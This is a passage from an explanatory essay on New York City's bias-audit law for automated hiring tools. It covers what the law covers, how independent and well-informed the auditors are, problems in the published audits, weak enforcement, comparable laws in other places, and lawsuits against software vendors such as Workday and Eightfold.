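The rules also set no minimum ratio. In one of the city's example audits, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. The example includes only 12 Asian women, but this law would let the employer keep using the tool even if the sample were much larger. But an employer that uses a tool without an audit can be fined up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

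### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer and combine its score with other criteria, using weights that applicants can't see. The first needs an audit because it gives the score 40 percent of the weight, experience 35 and education 25. The second gives the score 35 percent and experience 40, so it doesn't need one unless it lets the score overrule other conclusions.

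For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs, and others may have had an audit but not published it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. Most of the sample came from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The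 students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sends only to applicants.

Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. An inspector could then tell whether a tool is covered by looking at the software. Some employers would have to pay for audits of scores that hardly affect anyone, but that seems worthwhile to make clear who has to comply.

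### Independence and access

An auditor in New York must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, so these "independent" auditors are internal by the contract test that Birhane and colleagues use.

An auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. One auditor stated whether tools had "passed" various standards, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, but clients may also have kept bad results private.

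The law gives auditors no right to examine the tool itself. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) point out that the law also puts no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. An auditor may therefore have only the records of past applications that the employer or vendor supplies. Cen and Alur (2024) compare what an auditor could learn from other kinds of access in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*.

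| Access to | What the auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Whether a group is missing or under-represented | How the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce very different models |
| Training procedure | What the developers trained the model to achieve | How well it achieves this for each group |
| The model's structure, without its learned values | What information goes in and how the parts connect | How the finished model treats anybody |
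| The finished model, by black-box access | How it responds to any input the auditor chooses | What the developers intended and whether they took care |
| The finished model's learned values | The same, with a view of the model's inner workings | What the developers intended and whether they took care |

Cen and Alur conclude that auditors need at least black-box access, because only the finished model provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. An auditor with black-box access can also swap the names on résumés, which past records don't allow. But access to the training procedure can expose a bad decision early. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's developers gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts, which unintentionally promoted emotional content.

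Somebody also has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear, a choice Cen and Alur compare to a legal presumption. In the earlier example of 40 comments about women, the interval for the gap ran from about −1 to 21 points. If the law presumes that the filter is fair, the company wins, because the true gap could be zero. If the company has to prove that the gap is below 5 points, it loses, because the true gap could be 21. New York's rules leave this choice open because they call for a "statistically significant" audit but don't define the test.

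Even full access to one program may not reveal how it contributes to discrimination. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that a résumé parser can be unbiased on its own and still contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with other software. For example, one company's parser might fail to read dates in a format common abroad, another company's ranking program might treat the missing dates as unemployment, and the employer might reject anyone with a long gap, even though each part could pass its own audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi rely on published research and legal texts rather than tests of real systems, but their argument is a good reason to audit the whole hiring process.

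### Lessons from a company that sells compliance software

The founder and the lead data scientist of Eticas.ai describe automating the New York audits in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). The company sells the resulting software as a "lite" version of a more comprehensive product. They argue that the impact ratio doesn't show whether a tool judges qualifications accurately, and that auditing only the tool misses the decisions people make before and after it runs. Both arguments help sell the more comprehensive product, but independent researchers have made similar criticisms.

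Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would also abolish the rule that lets auditors omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the census figures they cite, Native American women are 0.11 percent of New York's population, and men of two or more races are 1.57 percent. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20 percent of impact ratios for this reason. But ratios for tiny groups can be very unstable. The city already requires auditors to publish the number of applicants and the selection or scoring rate for any group they exclude, and auditors could add that the result is unresolved.

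New York City's rules require auditors to rely on records of the tool's actual use when there are enough of them, so the claim that the law doesn't specify data requirements is wrong. But the rules don't limit how old the records can be or require that any come from New York.

Their most useful suggestion is that regulators fully test a small share of audited systems themselves, since an auditor usually has to trust the client to supply honest data. This advice is more persuasive than the rest because such tests could embarrass the company's own clients.

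### What vendors leave out

An organisation that buys software without an audit may have to rely on what the vendor chooses to disclose. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 copies of a 23-question form that vendors complete for American state and local governments, and interviewed 19 people who fill in or read these forms.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. But 21 of the 39 forms gave no performance results, including 18 that mentioned a measure without giving figures. 22 of the forms got the lowest of three marks for information about training data. One vendor wrote only that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Another reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" and didn't describe the test. A city can't learn from answers like these whether a product makes more mistakes with one group's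 texts than with another's.

Vendors had reasons to be vague. The coalition of governments behind the form publishes many completed copies, so detailed answers could help a competitor or a lawyer, and several vendors treated the form mainly as advertising. Some officials didn't want technical detail either. Kuehnert and colleagues, who worked with the coalition during the study, see the forms as a way to start a conversation. A city could then ask for error rates by group and permission to run its own tests before it signs a contract, when it has the most bargaining power.

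### What the published audits contain

Employers in New York have to publish more than vendors do on these forms, but the published figures are often hard to use. Of the 44 reports that contained Gerchick and colleagues' 116 audits, 75 percent used records of real applicants and 16 percent used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the rest. In at least one report that used test data, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results had nothing to do with how the tool scores people.

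Audits based on real applicants can also mislead. The rules let auditors pool records from several employers and different jobs. Pooling can hide large gaps at particular employers, as it did in the pymetrics data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. Audits posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to include results from the same analysis.

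Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the rules don't let auditors fill the gaps by guessing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing applicants could make. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race, then

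*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool selected 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 50 percent of the group with the highest selection rate, which gives an impact ratio of 0.90. If another 50 applicants are of unknown race, the true selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 30 to 63 percent, and the ratio from 0.60 to 1.27. Both limits assume that all 50 are Black. The lower limit also assumes that the tool rejected them all, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

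On these assumptions, 70 percent of the impact ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the share fell to 28 percent.

Published figures on how often tools fail the four-fifths rule differ widely, probably mostly because they count different things. Wright and colleagues counted ratios and found 9 of 386, or 2.3 percent, below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found at least one such ratio in 53 percent of them. If each ratio has a 2.3 percent chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42 percent of audits with 23 ratios will contain at least one.

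Both figures may also be too low. In interviews for a companion study to Wright and colleagues' paper, auditors said many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took a report with ratios below 0.8 off its website, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

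Other audits disappeared when an employer or auditor posted the next year's version at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws create a central public register, require employers to keep old audits available, and set a standard machine-readable format. A register would also spare future researchers hundreds of hours of searching.

### Who checks the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This works badly when applicants can't tell whether the law covers the tool that rejected them. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had taken no enforcement action in the law's first 14 months. Gerchick and colleagues still knew of none in 2025.

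In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), city officials had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75 percent of them never reached the department. City officials hadn't followed their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

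Nobody has proved that the 17 potential problems were violations, but a difference this large suggests the city's checks were superficial. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools.

The department now has more resources to do so. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has increased its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm alert from November, advises companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list their hiring tools. But the department is also pursuing pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so it isn't clear how much attention hiring audits will get. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026)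 orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees, which could give the council evidence for amending the older law.

### Duties in other places

Other governments divide the work differently.

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Employers | Annual audit, published results, notice to applicants |
| Illinois, amended Human Rights Act | Employers | Notice that they use AI, and a ban on using it to discriminate |
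| California, employment regulations | Employers and their agents | A ban on discriminatory automated decisions, and four years of records |
| Colorado, Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 | Developers and employers | Impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers and employers | Representative training data, risk management and documentation for providers; human oversight and monitoring for employers |

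The Illinois amendments took effect in January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California's regulations, which date from October 2025, don't require an audit, but they make evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when someone sues, including the quality of the tests and the employer's response to the results. This gives employers a reason to respond to a bad audit, which New York's law does not. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reported in July that the state's regulators were paying closer attention to AI hiring tools.

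The EU's act classifies recruitment software as "high-risk". As passed in 2024, it requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. It also lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, under strict conditions when they need it to detect and correct bias. This could ease the shortage of demographic data that limits the New York audits. But in some cases providers can assess their own compliance, and the act doesn't make employers publish figures for each group.

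The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for recruitment software until as late as December 2027. Colorado's legislators postponed their act from February to June 2026. Sharma and Molamohammadi also note that the act leaves unclear what information an impact assessment needs. Anyone planning an audit around either law will need to check its current text.

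US federal policy has turned against one of the main legal grounds for challenging biased software. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which rest on adverse impact rather than intent. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal officials went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. But Congress wrote disparate impact into that law in 1991, and neither an order nor a memo can repeal it. Applicants can still sue, though they may have to pay for evidence that a federal agency would once have gathered.

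### What a court needs besides a metric

An impact ratio is only the beginning of a disparate impact case. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 American lawsuits, complaints and investigations involving algorithms. In a typical employment case, the argument would run as follows:

1. The applicants show that a particular practice caused a gap that is too large to be chance and large enough to matter.
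2. The employer can reply that the practice is necessary for its business.
3. The applicants can still win if they show that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose about as well.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the software selects everyone with a driving licence. Forty people in A and 60 in B have one, so the impact ratio is 0.67 and the gap is statistically significant (*z* is about 2.8). The employer has a good defence if the job is delivering parcels, but probably not if it is answering telephones. Every fairness metric calculated from these selections would be the same for both jobs.

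An auditor can help with the third step by comparing models. Developers can often train several models that are equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. If one has an impact ratio of 0.70 and another 0.85, the employer will find it hard to justify the first. Chien and colleagues warn that there is still no efficient way to search for such alternatives, and outsiders rarely have the data to train them.

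A fairness toolkit could recommend a correction that an American employer can't lawfully use. Giving each group its own threshold can equalise error rates, but since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests.

A gap can also disappear once investigators account for other factors. When customers complained that the Apple Card's credit decisions discriminated against women, New York's financial regulator used regression analysis to compare similar applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain each decision by factors such as income, debt and missed payments. That finding may settle the legal question, but some concerns about fairness remain, because past discrimination can affect a person's credit history. Rental applicants made that argument against SafeRent, a tenant-screening company, which settled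 in 2024 for $2.28 million and agreed to change its software.

### Suing the vendor

An applicant rejected by software may not know whether to blame the employer or the software's maker. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the age-discrimination case mentioned at the beginning, the applicants are suing the maker, Workday. Chien and colleagues report that more than 10,000 businesses use Workday's platform and that the applicants also allege discrimination by race and disability.

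Workday argued that it doesn't make hiring decisions and that employment law therefore doesn't apply to it. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. According to the complaint, employers had delegated a traditional part of hiring to Workday by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others. The judge decided only that the applicants had a plausible claim.

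If the theory succeeds, it would address a weakness of New York's law, which puts every duty on employers, who may be unable to inspect the software. Vendors would have a financial reason to test their products and give auditors access. But they might voluntarily disclose even less, since anything they publish could become evidence.

Mills describes another approach, taken in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*. The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are consumer reports, like credit reports, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law gives people the right to see a report about them and dispute its contents. An applicant who won on this ground could check a score for mistakes without proving discrimination.

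### The case for and against mandatory audits

The main objection to laws like New York's is that they give false assurance. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", though the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. The audits also cost money and may drive some employers away from the software. Columbia News Service found that some had stopped using it even though nobody was enforcing the law. Dropping the software helps applicants only if the people who replace it are fairer, and Wright and colleagues point out that employers don't have to publish any figures on bias among human recruiters.

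The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. An employer that never posts its audit risks at most $1,500 a day for each tool, or about $550,000 a year. One that posts an impact ratio of 0.6 may give plaintiffs evidence for a much more expensive lawsuit. A legislature could bar the use of published results against employers. That would probably produce more audits, but applicants would lose one of the best reasons to want them. A better compromise might protect an employer for a few months after publication if it repairs or withdraws the tool.

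The strongest argument for mandatory audits is that outsiders can use even flawed results. Without published audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the random scores and the Comptroller could not have rechecked the city's work. Disclosure is fuller in mortgage lending, where American lenders have to report data on their applications. In 2022 a federal agency used that data to study racial disparities at credit unions. Applicants turned down by one credit union, Navy Federal, cited the research when they sued the following year.

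So the case for making employers disclose their figures is stronger than the case for treating an audit as proof that a tool is fair. Disclosure alone would still let the employer decide what to do about a bad result. A law could set a limit and require any employer that crosses it to explain the gap, fix the tool or stop using it by a fixed date. The limit could be loose, and an employer with a good explanation could keep its tool, but it would have to give that explanation to a regulator who had seen the figures.
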